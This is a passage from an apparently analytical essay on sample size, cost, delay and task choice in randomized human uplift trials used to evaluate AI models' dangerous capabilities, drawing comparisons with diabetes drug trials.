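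A study can also reach significance with very few people if each of them does many tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found a significant benefit from working with an AI agent when five people worked on reproducing the computations in 20 scientific papers. All five were authors of the study, which acknowledges that this could have biased the result and that the small group limits how far the finding generalises.

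**Pooling across tasks.** Averaging each person's scores on five tasks reduces the effect of luck. If the scores have a correlation of 0.3, the average has only 44% of the variance of a single score, so 22 people per arm give the same precision as 50 would with one task. This works well if AI helps about equally with every task. If it raises performance by one standard deviation on one task and does nothing for the other four, the average rises by only 0.2 standard deviations, and a pooled study would need about 136 people per arm. Testing the five tasks separately with a Bonferroni correction would need about 21. A hierarchical model, like the one Hong and colleagues used, is a compromise between pooling and separate tests, but it can still pull an alarming result on one task towards the lower average.

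**Trials shared between developers.** Three developers who each run a study with 50 people per arm need 300 people. If they share one control arm, they need 200. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests that AI safety institutes combine data from several developers to detect trends across the industry. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had worked on uplift studies, and they report that shared libraries of tasks are among the solutions now emerging. But companies finish their models at different times and may not want rivals to know about their upcoming models. Also, if the people in a shared control arm happen to do unusually well, all three models will look less helpful than they are.

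A better method can help even more in tests without volunteers. Using the illustrative success rates given earlier, Kaur calculates that if a harm occurs once in a thousand prompts, one failed campaign by skilled attackers provides as much evidence as about 4,400 benchmark prompts that produce no harm.

### Cost, delay and scarce experts

The most obvious objection to a minimum size is cost. At $10,000 per person, a study with 95% power to detect a doubling from 5% would cost about $12 million. That is a small fraction of what drug companies paid for a single heart trial, and a large AI company could afford it for an important model, but a university or a small developer probably could not. Even a company that could afford the study might do more good by spending the $12 million on safeguards. Opponents of the diabetes trials made a similar argument, listing research that the same resources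 could have paid for, such as comparisons between existing drugs.

A rule can allow for this by letting developers skip the trial if they apply the safeguards. Anthropic already treats its recent models this way for known chemical and biological weapons. A developer would then need a large study only to release a model without the safeguards, and would run one only if it expected to save more than the study cost.

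Delay is a harder problem. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* concedes that large studies can take months and that repeating them too often could halt testing. It proposes predicting a new model's uplift from its scores on ordinary benchmarks, and running human trials only as spot checks or when the prediction is worrying. This would be fast, but the predictions have to be based on past trials, and the paper's table contains only nine uplift ratios from five studies, most of them small and on different tasks. A formula that used several benchmarks could fit nine numbers almost perfectly and still predict badly. The method would first need large trials at regular intervals.

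The two-stage approach used for diabetes drugs also reduces delay, because a company can start selling while the larger trial continues. For AI, the second trial might finish after the developer has replaced the model, but its result would still help set the starting assumption for the next model. The approach fails for a model that anyone can download, since the developer can't withdraw it if the second trial goes badly.

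The shortage of experts limits how large a test can be, and a rule that applied to every developer at once could make the shortage worse. When many diabetes trials began around the same time, companies competed for patients and for doctors qualified to run them. Hirshberg and Katz describe one trial that used 700 centres in 45 countries. If only a dozen people in a country can judge a new chemical weapon, no regulation will produce a panel of a hundred. A power calculation would still show what a test with those dozen experts couldn't rule out, and the regulator could decide in advance that the developer must apply safeguards in such cases.

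### Precise measurement of the wrong task

A large sample doesn't make up for a badly chosen task. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes a well-measured effect on a poor outcome as "a credible answer to the wrong question". The diabetes trials drew similar criticism. They compared new drugs with a placebo, while doctors and patients usually have to choose between several drugs. Most of the trials also left heart failure out of the main outcome, although that was the problem with saxagliptin.

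A minimum sample size could make this worse by pushing developers towards tasks that are cheap to repeat. Having a thousand people answer virology questions on a screen costs much less than putting a hundred in a laboratory. A regulator that sets a minimum sample size therefore has to approve the task as well.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes a way to check whether a safe task is a good stand-in for a dangerous one. Researchers would measure uplift on many pairs of tasks, one safe and one closer to the real danger, and see how well the first predicts the second. The paper recommends a minimum correlation of 0.25. At that minimum, uplift on the safe tasks would account for about 6% of the variation in uplift on the more dangerous ones. Showing that a correlation of 0.25 is greater than zero, with 80% power, would take about 98 pairs, or 196 uplift measurements, half of them on tasks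 that researchers want to avoid for safety reasons.

A small pilot study can show that a task is unsuitable before hundreds of people attempt it. The Los Alamos team concluded from its pilot that people without AI completed the bacterial experiment too often for it to reveal much uplift. A larger study of the same task would have measured that small difference more precisely, but at a much higher cost. The team suggests making such tasks harder by limiting the time, leaving out some materials or mislabelling samples.
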